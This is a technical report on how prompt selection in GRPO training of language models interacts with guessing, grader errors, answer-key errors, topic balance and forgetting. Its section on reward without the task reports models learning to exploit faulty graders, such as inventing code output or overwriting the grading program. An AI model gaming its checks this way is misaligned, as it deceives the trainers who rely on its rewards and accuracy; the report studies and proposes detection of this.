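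This argument confuses two kinds of learning. GRPO's update has no term for how well the trainer knows *p*, so a prompt with a thoroughly measured rate of 0.5 can move the model as much as one that the trainer has never tried. The experiments fit this objection:

| Selection | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.2% | 67.2% | 63.9% |
| Least evidence first | 42.3% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
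| INSIGHT | 43.6% | 68.5% | 65.0% |

Choosing the prompts with the least evidence did no better than choosing at random. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing by estimated difficulty alone. This reached 64.6%, so difficulty accounts for most of INSIGHT's gain. The rest of the gain may not come from evidence either, because INSIGHT's difficulty score also favours prompts with pass rates near 0.3.

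Sampling hundreds of rollouts for every prompt is not a general solution, because the model changes while the rollouts are being collected. Wu and colleagues found that prompts selected from old records gave smaller gradients than prompts checked against the current model, and that many prompts moved between high, low and zero usefulness from step 500 to step 1,000. A trainer who collects 242 rollouts over many visits to a prompt gets a precise estimate, but it combines results from earlier versions of the model.

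Mislabelling prompts may harm training less than it harms claims about individual prompts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* compared models trained after excluding two different sets of prompts, one containing 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%. The models' accuracy differed by less than one point. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size, so it rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

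### Guessing

Even a perfectly measured pass rate can mislead if a model can pass without knowing anything. Item response theory handles this with the three-parameter model, whose curve levels off at the guessing parameter *c* instead of at zero:

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*s* − *b*)))

The information in one response becomes

*I* = *a*² × ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*))²

When a model picks at random among the four options of a multiple-choice question, *p* = *c* = 0.25 and the variance of the reward is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, three quarters of its maximum. Ninety per cent of groups of eight have mixed results, and GRPO's multiplier in a large group is 87% of its maximum. But the information is zero because *p* − *c* is zero. A slightly better model would still be guessing, so the result does not help tell the two models apart.

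The next table gives the values for *a* = 1:

| Pass rate | Reward variance | Information, four options | Information, open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.060 | 0.240 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.250 |
| 0.68 | 0.218 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Guessing removes the most information at the lower end of the range of pass rates that trainers prefer. At a pass rate of 0.4, a multiple-choice question loses three quarters of its information to guessing, while at 0.9 it is nearly as informative as an open question.

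A prompt with zero information can still change the model. If ability were the only thing that could change, the updates from lucky guesses would average out to zero. But a real network can also learn that the answer to this question is C. GRPO raises the probability of C whenever a rollout guesses it, and after enough training on the prompt, the model may pass every time without being any better at the subject.

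Open-ended questions largely avoid rewarding lucky guesses. If a trainer must use questions with four options, they could ask each question twice, with the options in a different order, and reward the model only if it is right both times. A pure guesser then succeeds one time in sixteen instead of one in four, but each reward requires two answers.

### Graders that make mistakes

A grader can reward a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or fail to reward a right one, which is a false negative. Gupta and Joshi find that which error is more common depends on what the grader checks. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because the notation differs, as with 1/2 and 0.5. Tests for computer code more often err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. Language models used as judges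 also tend to accept wrong answers. One accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on MATH500 and rejected 16.2% of the right ones.

If the grader accepts a share *f* of wrong answers and rejects a share *m* of right ones, the pass rate that the trainer sees is

seen pass rate = *f* + (1 − *f* − *m*) × *p*

With grading errors, the pass-rate curve has the same form as the curve with guessing. A false positive rate of *f* raises the minimum pass rate to *f*, and a false negative rate of *m* lowers the maximum to 1 − *m*. The grader then occasionally passes a wrong answer to a hopeless prompt or fails a correct answer to a solved one, so both kinds of prompt become contested.

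Dynamic sampling concentrates these errors because it keeps only mixed groups. Suppose that, of 1,000 prompts, a model always solves or always fails 800 and solves the other 200 half the time. With a perfect grader and groups of eight, about 198 groups are mixed, all from the 200. If the grader gets a random 2% of rollouts wrong, about 119 of the other 800 groups also become mixed, and they make up 38% of the groups that dynamic sampling keeps. In those from solved prompts, the only "failure" is usually a correct answer marked wrong, and GRPO gives it a large negative advantage of −2.65.

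Random errors like these partly cancel. When advantages are rewards minus the group mean, they shrink the average update by the factor 1 − *f* − *m* without changing its direction. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500 even when the trainers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%. Hard prompts suffer most. With *f* and *m* both at 10%, a prompt that the model solves half the time keeps 64% of its information about ability, but one that it solves 5% of the time keeps only 25%. (These percentages are a calculation from the formula above and the two-parameter curve.)

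Real verifier errors tend to cluster within a group of answers to the same prompt. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of 24,998 mathematics problems. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight verdicts provided about as much evidence about the error rate as 1.7 independent verdicts would. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and about 0.69 for answers with square roots. A verifier that can't read a form of answer tends to reject it in every rollout, which makes a solved prompt look hopeless instead of contested. Xin acknowledges that part of the correlation may reflect difficulty, since a group without correct answers can't contain a false negative.

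An error in the answer key is worse, because it affects every rollout on every visit. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, revisited reports that models learn almost as well from wrong keys as from right ones. The supposedly wrong keys in that work were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been judged incorrect, but at least 16% of them were correct. Zhu and Kang removed the correct ones and trained the same model on 12,769 problems whose keys were all wrong. It scored 9 points lower on MATH500 than it did when trained with correct keys, and about the same as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

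Selecting contested prompts did not repair the damage from wrong answer keys. With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to GRPO, two of which use dynamic sampling. None was consistently better than plain GRPO, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on correct ones, because the wrong keys were answers it already tended to give. A filter on pass rates would therefore treat these prompts as good training material.

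### Rules with two readings

Sometimes the grader applies its rule consistently but the rule is unclear. Suppose a user asks a model to find a shop's top ten customers in a database. "Top" could mean the customers who placed the most orders or those who spent the most. If the model chooses each reading half the time and the answer key accepts only one, the prompt has a pass rate of 0.5. The update teaches the model which reading the person who wrote the key had in mind. That is useful if the keys for all similar questions use the same reading, but if some use the other, the updates conflict.

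Such problems can be common. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model must translate into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). They attribute errors in this kind of data partly to the ambiguity of ordinary language, but they don't count the ambiguous questions separately. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the originals.

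Rules for a model's behaviour are harder to check than database queries, because there is often no answer key to correct. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for unclear rules by writing scenarios that set two legitimate values against each other and giving them to twelve leading models. The models diverged strongly in more than 70,000 scenarios, and strong divergence predicted problems in the written rules, such as principles that contradict each other or allow several interpretations. Such problems can also cause mixed results from a single model, so a trainer who selects contested prompts from this kind of material may collect the cases that the rules fail to decide.

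A better judge doesn't solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi separate the judge's errors from the rubric's, and describe a medical training run in which a strong judge's error rate didn't grow. Other judges, working without the rubric, still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that a rule is clear, because judges share mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the votes of nine leading models together carried about as much information as two independent votes.

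### Reward without the task

Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, but a mistake that the model can cause on purpose becomes a lesson in its own right. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show this with sums of decimal numbers, where they could always calculate the true answer. Two small models started with about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a perfect grader. The researchers then built specific faults into the grader:

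| Fault in the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar end point |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The two words had different effects because they came with different habits. To use "Certainly", the model only had to put the word before its usual working. To use "python", it wrote computer code that it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the result of training depends on how often the rewarded habit appears at the start and whether it occurs with correct answers. The grader's initial error rate is a poor guide to the result. When they accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the grader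 made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse.

A filter on pass rates drops prompts affected by such a fault only after the model has learned to exploit it. At first only some rollouts contain the rewarded word, so the prompt is contested and the filter keeps it. Once all the rollouts contain the word, the prompt looks solved and the filter drops it. By about step 50 of the experiment with near misses, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer and most of the learning signal was gone.

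The risk is highest on prompts that the model can't solve honestly. Suppose that a model honestly solves a prompt with probability *h* and that 5% of its other attempts fool the grader. Tricks then account for about 5% of the rewarded attempts if *h* is 0.5, 83% if *h* is 0.01, and all of them if *h* is zero. Even when *h* is zero, about a third of groups of eight attempts contain both rewarded and unrewarded attempts. Dynamic sampling discards groups in which every attempt failed, but it keeps these mixed groups, where the only rewarded attempts are tricks.

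In training runs, models sometimes learn to exploit a faulty grader, but not always. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which the model could overwrite the program that graded it. Cheating emerged most readily when honest attempts earned little reward. By the end, one model cheated in 99.9% of its attempts, and its true accuracy was 1.2%. In another experiment with an editable grader, only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. A third study trained a model on programming problems with weak tests, which raised the reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, so a faulty test is dangerous mainly when the model can find its weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

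### What item statistics could catch

Test builders have long had to find bad items among thousands, and two of their checks could apply to prompts. The simpler one is to look for negative discrimination, where stronger test takers do worse on an item. The classic cause is a wrong answer key. Suppose a model's average pass rate at four checkpoints is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, while its pass rate on one prompt is 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The correlation between the two is −0.99, and the most likely explanation is that the key contains a wrong answer, which the model gives less often as it improves.

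This works well on benchmarks. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) used the pattern of many models' answers to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks. Experts read the flagged questions and found real faults in up to 84% of them.

When this check is used in training, the checkpoints must not have trained on the prompts being checked, because a memorized wrong answer would hide the fault. Checking 10,000 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt from each of four checkpoints takes 320,000 rollouts, about 8% of the 3.9 million that HIVE used to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

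The other check, item fit, compares a prompt's pass rate at each level of ability with the rate that its fitted curve predicts. The difference, divided by its standard error, shows whether chance could explain it:

*z* = (observed rate − predicted rate) / √(predicted rate × (1 − predicted rate) / number of rollouts)

If the curve predicts a 20% pass rate for a weak checkpoint and the observed rate is 60%, *z* is 2.8 with eight rollouts and 5.7 with 32. A pass rate that stays well above zero at the lowest abilities suggests guessing or a lenient grader. A pass rate that levels off well below 100% at the highest abilities suggests that the grader rejects some correct answers or that the question can be read in two ways.

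With 32 rollouts per checkpoint, checking 10,000 prompts takes 1.28 million rollouts, a third as many as HIVE's training run used. A cutoff of 2 would flag roughly 5% of sound prompts by chance at each checkpoint, or about 500 of 10,000. Some sound prompts will also fit poorly because they test a skill that develops at its own pace. A poor fit is therefore a reason to read the prompt, not to delete it, and the reading may cost more than the rollouts. In Zhu and Kang's work, one person proposed each correction to the database questions and a second checked it.

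Repairing a known weakness can take much less time or money. Gupta and Joshi report that asking a small model to recheck only the rejected answers added 6% to the time per step and raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points, though the recheck catches only false negatives. In another study, an automated procedure repaired nine of eleven programming tasks that a model could cheat on, for a total of $3.60.

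Negative discrimination and item fit can both miss cheating, because both depend on a measure of ability. If that measure comes from the same faulty grader, a model that learns to cheat seems to become more able, and the prompts that reward cheating seem to discriminate very well. The trainer needs some answers marked by a grader that the model has not learned to fool. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect grader at every tenth step let training recover from the faults that had made it stop early, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it at every second step.

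Looking for cheating is easier than preventing it. If 5% of rewarded rollouts involve cheating, someone who reads 59 of them chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The search should start with rare passes on hard prompts, where cheating makes up the largest share of the reward.

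## How does selection change what the model is trained on?

Favouring contested prompts changes the mix of material the model practises on, even if every such prompt is sound and every grade is correct. Whether this also changes what the model learns depends on which groups the trainer discards. Some would have had no effect on the update, while others would have shifted it in a particular direction.

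### The selected distribution

Call the chance that a trainer uses a group from a given prompt the prompt's keep chance. Selection then changes the prompt's share of the training material as follows:

selected share = original share × keep chance / average keep chance

A prompt that makes up 1% of the dataset and has twice the average keep chance makes up 2% of the selected batch.

*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for methods that keep every prompt but give some more weight. A prompt's weight, which is the credit for each unit of improvement in its pass rate, replaces its chance of being kept. The divisor in the formula changes the length of the step but not its direction, so the weights affect the direction only through their relative sizes.

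A prompt's share of the batch can differ from its share of the update, because some groups affect the update more than others and silent groups don't affect it at all.

### Discarding only silent groups

Silent groups add nothing to the GRPO update, so dynamic sampling lengthens the step without changing its expected direction:

average update over mixed groups = average update over all groups / share of mixed groups

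Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups are silent for one model on Big-Math. At that rate, the step is about 1.8 times as long (1/0.56).

*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) proves a similar result within a single group. Removing rollouts with zero advantage leaves the group's expected gradient unchanged, and the gradient's length also stays the same if the software still divides by the original number of rollouts.

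Dynamic sampling leaves the direction of the update unchanged, which suggests that it should mainly affect training speed. A small comparison in *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) fits this. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.6% on four mathematics benchmarks when silent groups were removed and replaced, and 71.2% with plain GRPO.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that dynamic sampling distorts what the model learns from hard prompts. They prove that it multiplies the average advantage of a pass by 1/(1 − p^(G−1)) and that of a failure by 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)). For p = 0.1 and G = 8, the factors are 1.00 for a pass and 1.92 for a failure. They conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen instead of learning from the rare right ones.

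The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The factors are averages per kept rollout, and the filter also changes how many rollouts are kept. At this pass rate, a group contains 7.2 failures on average, but only about 3.8 of these are in groups with at least one pass. The filter therefore removes nearly half of the failures and nearly doubles the average advantage per failure. The failures' total effect stays the same, and the positive and negative advantages still cancel in every mixed group.

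Gan and colleagues' remedy, DA3PO, may work for a different reason. It doubles the advantage of each pass when fewer than half of a prompt's rollouts pass. On average this multiplies a hard prompt's update by about 2 − p, where p is the prompt's pass rate, because the score vectors of a model's own rollouts average to zero. DA3PO is therefore close to giving hard prompts up to twice their usual weight. The factor is this report's calculation, not part of Gan and colleagues' theorem. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, DA3PO scored 39.6% compared with DAPO's 34.6% on Qwen3-4B-Base, and 46.9% compared with 41.5% on Qwen3-8B-Base. Gan and colleagues reported each method's best checkpoint, which tends to make all the scores somewhat too high.

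### When silent groups are not really silent

Discarding groups leaves the direction of the gradient unchanged only if those groups would have contributed nothing to it. They do contribute if the training objective includes anything besides the reward that the filter checks.

A KL penalty acts on silent groups too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used 512 rollouts per prompt to find MATH problems with no variation in reward, and reported that the penalty dominated the update on them. Discarding these groups removes some of the pull towards the reference model. It also removes some of the effect of an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its word choices varied.

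Rewards for length or format can also produce an update when every answer is correct. In DAPO, as Gan and colleagues describe it, the dynamic sampling filter checks only correctness, while the advantages also include a penalty for very long answers. Suppose all eight answers are correct, but one is long enough to lose half a point. After dividing by the standard deviation, that answer has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have +0.38, the same values as if the long answer had been wrong. The filter discards this group, so the model isn't trained to shorten its answers on prompts it always solves.

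The filter must also be applied to the same rollouts that the update would use. A trainer that skips a prompt because every rollout in its last group got the same reward may miss a group with mixed rewards from the current model. When the trainer makes several updates from one batch, a larger first step moves the model further from the version that generated the rollouts, so clipping affects more of the later updates.

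Adam cancels much of the extra step length, but it rescales each parameter's update separately, and removing silent groups reduces the noise by different amounts for different parameters. The final step can therefore point in a somewhat different direction, even though the direction of the expected gradient doesn't change.

### Filters that change the objective

A band filter discards groups that would have changed the model. The table compares a prompt that the model solves half the time with one that it solves 99% of the time, using groups of eight. The lower two rows give the average GRPO multiplier per sampled group, counting discarded groups as zero.

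| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of mixed results | 0.992 | 0.077 | 13 |
| Chance of 2 to 6 passes | 0.930 | 0.0027 | 350 |
| Average multiplier, with or without silent groups | 0.464 | 0.026 | 18 |
| Average multiplier, only groups with 2 to 6 passes | 0.443 | 0.0012 | 380 |

Discarding silent groups favours the first prompt by about 13 to 1 in the batch, but the balance between the two prompts' updates stays at 18 to 1, as in plain GRPO. Keeping only groups with two to six passes favours the first prompt by about 350 to 1 in the batch and raises the ratio of the updates to about 380 to 1. (The calculation assumes that the difference between the mean score vectors of passes and failures is equally large for both prompts.)

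The band filter changes how much a prompt counts but not the average direction of its update, because the passes in a group with one pass are no different on average from those in a group with four. This gives a new objective that still rises with the pass rate p but is nearly flat at both ends. With plain GRPO and groups of eight, raising p from 0.9 to 1 increases the objective by about 12% as much as raising it from 0 to 1. With the band filter, the figure is about 4%.

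*ReNCE* (2026) uses a one-sided filter that keeps a prompt only if at least one rollout passes and no more than half do. This worked better for its training method than removing only silent groups. It also permanently removes any prompt on which more than 80% of rollouts pass. Because removal is permanent, a chance result in a single group can change the dataset for the rest of training. With groups of eight, a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.6 has about a two-thirds chance of removal within ten visits, even if the model does not improve.

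Selecting prompts before generating any rollouts also changes the objective. A method that aims for predicted pass rates near 0.5 may skip a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, even though its average update is nearly half as large as that of a prompt at 0.5. Replay, which reuses stored rollouts from earlier steps, changes the objective too, because a prompt counts twice if the trainer uses its group twice.

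### How a topic can disappear

The same formula applies to whole topics. Suppose that a dataset contains algebra problems, which the model solves half the time, and unit conversions, which it solves 99% of the time. With groups of eight, the share of unit conversions changes as follows:

| Share of the dataset | Share after discarding silent groups | Share with only 2 to 6 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
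| 90% | 41% | 2.5% |

If half the prompts in the dataset are unit conversions, a batch of 512 groups would contain about 37 groups of unit conversions under dynamic sampling and one or two under the band filter. The dataset's composition would therefore be a very poor guide to what the model is trained on.

A topic can also disappear from the batch while the model's average score on it is 50%. This happens if the model always solves half of the problems in the topic and never solves the rest, because all attempts at the same prompt then get the same result. A topic's share of the batch depends on how much results vary between attempts at the same prompt, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to that share. This matters for safety prompts, because a topic in which the model already behaves as intended almost every time would be among the first to shrink.

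Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Multi-Task GRPO*, using a mixture of reasoning tasks that includes number puzzles, logic puzzles and pattern-finding. They observe that the share of silent groups varies widely between tasks, so giving a weak task more weight may not produce more updates from it. They also warn that filtering biases the batch towards tasks with fewer silent groups. Plain GRPO's updates already have this bias.

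Their method, MT-GRPO, gives more weight to tasks on which the model scores poorly or improves slowly. Its sampler accounts for rejection rates so that the filtered batch contains the intended share of each task. The GRPO objective is zero both when a model gets everything right and when it gets everything wrong, so Ramesh and colleagues also use the actual rewards to set the weights. But when the weights depended on reward alone, nearly all the weight went to the weakest task at each moment, and the number puzzles received almost none for long periods.

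MT-GRPO raised accuracy on the weakest task by 16 to 28 points over plain GRPO and by 6 points over DAPO, while average accuracy stayed competitive. DAPO filters silent groups, and the smaller gain over it suggests that it did not worsen the imbalance, though it also differs from plain GRPO in other ways.

Enforcing such shares can take many rollouts. To fill half of a 512-group batch with mixed groups on unit conversions, a trainer would need about 3,300 prompts and 26,500 rollouts. The algebra half would need about 260 prompts and 2,100 rollouts. Nearly all the mixed unit-conversion groups would contain seven passes and one failure, so a grader that sometimes rejects correct answers could seriously harm training.

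A quota also fixes only the balance between topics. Within each topic, the filter still favours the prompts with mixed results.

### Undoing the shift with weights

A trainer can skip some prompts without changing the objective by giving the remaining ones suitable weights:

weight = average keep chance / prompt's keep chance

A prompt with half the average keep chance counts twice when it does appear. This standard statistical correction is called importance weighting.

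*Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies it to GRPO. The paper's method, DPPO, ranks the prompts in each batch by the average size of their advantages when the model last answered them. With rewards of 1 or 0, this average is twice the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the highest-ranked prompts are those closest to an even split. DPPO then removes a fixed fraction of the lower half before generating rollouts. It applies a similar rule to individual rollouts, which reduces the computation needed for the update.

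If DPPO drops 90% of the prompts in the lower half, it keeps 55% of all prompts. Each remaining prompt from the lower half has a weight of 5.5, and each one from the upper half has a weight of 0.55. Lower-half prompts make up one eleventh of the kept batch, but the weighting restores their share to half.

The correction works only if every prompt has a nonzero chance of selection. If a filter excludes all prompts with a recorded pass rate above 0.75, weighting the remaining prompts cannot correct for their absence.

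Large weights also make the update noisier. Zhu and colleagues bound its variance in two parts, one from differences between prompts and one from the randomness of rollouts. Pruning multiplies the second part by at most 1.42 when the pruned fraction is 70%, and by about 3.0 when it is 90%. If all prompts gave equally strong updates, 100 prompts kept under the 90% rule would be about as informative as 33 unweighted ones. The bound on the first part holds only if lower-half prompts have much weaker updates than average. At 90%, their squared updates must average no more than a tenth of the overall average, which is plausible if most of these prompts give silent groups.

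On the MATH dataset, DPPO made training 2.37 times as fast with Qwen3-4B and 1.90 times as fast with Qwen3-8B. The accuracy results are harder to explain:

| Method | Qwen3-4B, six benchmarks | Qwen3-8B, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.4% | 33.6% |
| GRESO (pruning without the correction) | 35.1% | 35.5% |
| DPPO | 36.8% | 36.9% |

If the weights restore GRPO's expected update, there is no obvious reason for DPPO to beat GRPO by more than three points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this lead to DPPO's shift toward informative prompts, but the weights are meant to cancel that shift. About half the lead comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. DPPO also packs several short prompts into one sequence, which in effect enlarges the batch. The experiments compare different pruning rules but not the same rule with and without weights, so they are better evidence for the gain in speed than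 for the value of the weights.

*Cost-Aware Learning* limits the noise by mixing its uneven sampling with a share α of uniform sampling. No sample can then have a weight above 1/α, which is 10 when α is 10%. The method samples from rollouts the model has already generated, so unlike DPPO it can't reduce the compute needed to generate them.

### Changing the mixture on purpose

Restoring the original distribution makes sense only if that distribution was good. A dataset's proportions often result from some problems being easier to collect than others. Sun and colleagues argue that no single set of weights is best for every purpose, and that the choice depends on how much the trainer cares about hard prompts.

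They also see a weakness in weights based on the pass rate alone. Early in training, most prompts may have pass rates near zero and so receive nearly the same weight, though some are much closer to being solvable. Their method, CurveRL, compares each prompt with other recent prompts:

weight = density of prompts at this pass rate / share of prompts at or below it

For example, suppose that 40% of recent mixed groups of eight had one pass and 5% had seven passes. A group with one pass gets a weight of 0.4/0.4 = 1, and a group with seven gets 0.05/1 = 0.05. If training later reverses these shares, the first weight stays at 1 and the second rises to 0.4. A group with seven passes then counts eight times as much as before, although its pass rate is the same. CurveRL's weights therefore depend on the other prompts in the dataset, much as an item's classical difficulty depends on who takes the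 test.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy with one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5% | 33.8% |
| GRPO | 16.1% | 32.6% |
| MaxRL | 16.9% | 37.7% |
| CurveRL | 17.1% | 39.9% |

The three training methods differed only in how they weighted prompts. The weights had little effect on accuracy with one attempt but greatly changed the range of problems the model could sometimes solve. Some of the difference may come from the overall size of the update, which also changes with the weights.

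In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask whether rejecting easy material can preserve rare ways of solving a problem. They use a simplified model in which a solution is a path of reasoning steps from a question to an answer. Common solutions use only likely steps, while rare solutions include an unlikely one. Some questions have only rare correct solutions. They prove that, with enough training, plain policy gradient and GRPO without a KL penalty make the rare solutions vanishingly unlikely. When easy material is rejected, every valid solution keeps a substantial probability.

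They also ran a small simulation with two tasks, training on only the first:

| Training | Common solutions | Rare solutions | Invalid solutions | Valid solutions to the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 21.1% |
| Plain policy gradient | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| With rejection | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% | 55.9% |

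Rejection preserved the rare solutions, but a third of the model's attempts at the first task were still invalid. Bu and colleagues warn that training with rejection can eventually make the model worse at other tasks that share reasoning steps with the first, and suggest a KL penalty to avoid this.

They present their result as support for discarding prompts on which every answer is correct. But the rule in their proof discards any solution whose probability is above a threshold, including solutions in mixed groups. Removing only silent groups doesn't change the expected direction of the update, so it can't provide the protection they prove. They also caution that their model leaves out much of what happens in a large language model.

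### Does practice at one difficulty help at others?

A shift towards prompts of medium difficulty would matter less if practice on them also improved performance on easier and harder ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. For each of six datasets, they estimated the difficulty of every question by fitting a Rasch model, from item response theory, to the published results of more than 4,000 language models. They then sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine.

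The model improved less on groups whose difficulty was further from that of the training group. Training sometimes reduced accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard, for example, training on the hardest questions made the model less accurate on the easy ones. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of questions from many academic subjects, training on the easiest group helped much more with nearby groups than with those in the harder half. Transfer between difficulty groups also varied by dataset and model. It was close to zero on ARC, a set of school science questions. On school mathematics problems, it was moderate for Qwen models and small for Llama models.

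The study found broadly similar patterns across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. But some groups were small, with only 117 questions in each ARC group, and the models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on given answers. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and may transfer differently. A filter that follows the current pass rate also moves to harder prompts as the model improves, whereas Kordi and colleagues kept each model on one difficulty level throughout.

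Their results still give trainers a reason to test easy and hard questions separately. Human labels are a poor way to sort the questions, because the estimated difficulties had little or no correlation with most human measures, such as school grade. Difficulties estimated from many models also stay fixed while one model trains, so a trainer could use them to check whether a filter is gradually removing part of the difficulty range.

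### Remedies from adaptive testing

Adaptive tests have a similar problem with topics. *Computerized adaptive testing* (2010) points out that choosing the item with the most information ignores the item's subject. A student could get mostly algebra items only because they best match the student's estimated ability.

Test builders respond with content balancing, which fixes the share of each topic in advance. *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024) describes this for a physics test that students take repeatedly during a course. From the second item on, the software chooses a concept, such as Newton's third law, and then selects an item on that concept. The shares can match those in the original test, so a shorter adaptive version still covers the same concepts.

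A training quota works in much the same way, but it must count mixed groups instead of prompts. On a test, a correct answer to an easy item still counts towards the score and towards coverage of the topic. In GRPO, a silent group takes up a place in the batch without contributing to the update. Reserving half the prompts for unit conversions therefore doesn't guarantee them half the training, which is why Ramesh and colleagues' sampler takes rejection rates into account.

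*DUMP* favours data sources with large average advantages and adds a bonus for those it has sampled little. This sends more rollouts to sources from which the model can still learn and fewer to sources with consistent results. Unlike a fixed quota, it does not guarantee a topic any particular share of training.

A second remedy, exposure control, limits how often each item appears. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) defines an item's exposure rate as the number of times test takers receive it divided by the number of test takers. Without a limit, the most informative items appear so often that test takers may memorize them. A model can also memorize a prompt it trains on repeatedly, so exposure control is useful in training too.

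Testing programmes control exposure in several ways. In the Sympson–Hetter method, which *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) describes, the software selects an item and then uses it only with a certain probability. Another method, *a*-stratified selection, saves each item for the point in the test where it is most useful. *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) describes giving each test taker a randomly chosen pool of items with fixed shares for each topic. If an item has at most a 20% chance of entering the pool, at most 20% of test takers will see it on average.

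Some training methods include a similar limit, although it isn't described as exposure control. MoPPS, for example, chooses from a random set of candidates at each step. If that set contains 10% of the dataset, no prompt can be selected in more than about 10% of steps, however close its pass rate is to one half.

*Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* notes that the Sympson–Hetter method, which limits the use of popular items, may not increase the use of rarely selected ones. A training filter that ignores solved prompts has the same weakness, so a trainer who wants to keep sampling them needs a minimum selection rate as well as a maximum. Reserving 51 places in each batch of 512 for random prompts would revisit each of 10,000 prompts about once every 200 steps. Visits to a solved prompt would show whether the model could still solve it, but they would rarely train the model on it, because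 most would give a silent group.

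## What happens to prompts the model already solves?

A prompt adds nothing to the update when all its rollouts pass, but the update still affects the model's answers to it, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on prompts the model solves only some of the time can therefore make it fail prompts it used to solve.

Suppose a model always solves a set of problems whose answers are exact fractions, and the trainer adds physics problems whose answers are decimals rounded to two places. The model rounds its answers in successful physics rollouts, so training strengthens the habit of rounding. The model may then start to write 0.33 where a fraction problem requires 1/3. As long as every attempt at the fraction problems still succeeds, their rewards don't counteract the habit.

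The one-ability model from item response theory cannot represent such a loss. If training raises the ability s and every prompt has a positive discrimination, every pass rate rises. Adding more abilities makes no difference if all the discriminations are positive, because GRPO's updates then never lower any ability. For a pass rate to fall, a prompt must have a negative discrimination for something that training strengthens, as the fraction problems do for rounding. (This is a calculation from the idealized models above, not a published result.)

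Some solved prompts are much more secure than others. On the log-odds scale, where the item curve becomes a straight line, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.999 must fall by about 4 units to reach 0.95, while one at 0.97 has to fall by only 0.5. The model is likely to pass all eight attempts at either prompt, so a trainer can't tell from one group of eight which prompt is at risk.

### When the loss corrects itself

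When a model begins to fail a prompt it had solved, its answers to that prompt are again a mix of passes and failures. If the trainer samples the prompt at that point, GRPO gives the rare failure a large negative advantage, and the update pushes the model back towards the passing answers. This also works with dynamic sampling, provided that the prompt stays in the dataset and the software discards only groups in which every answer gets the same reward.

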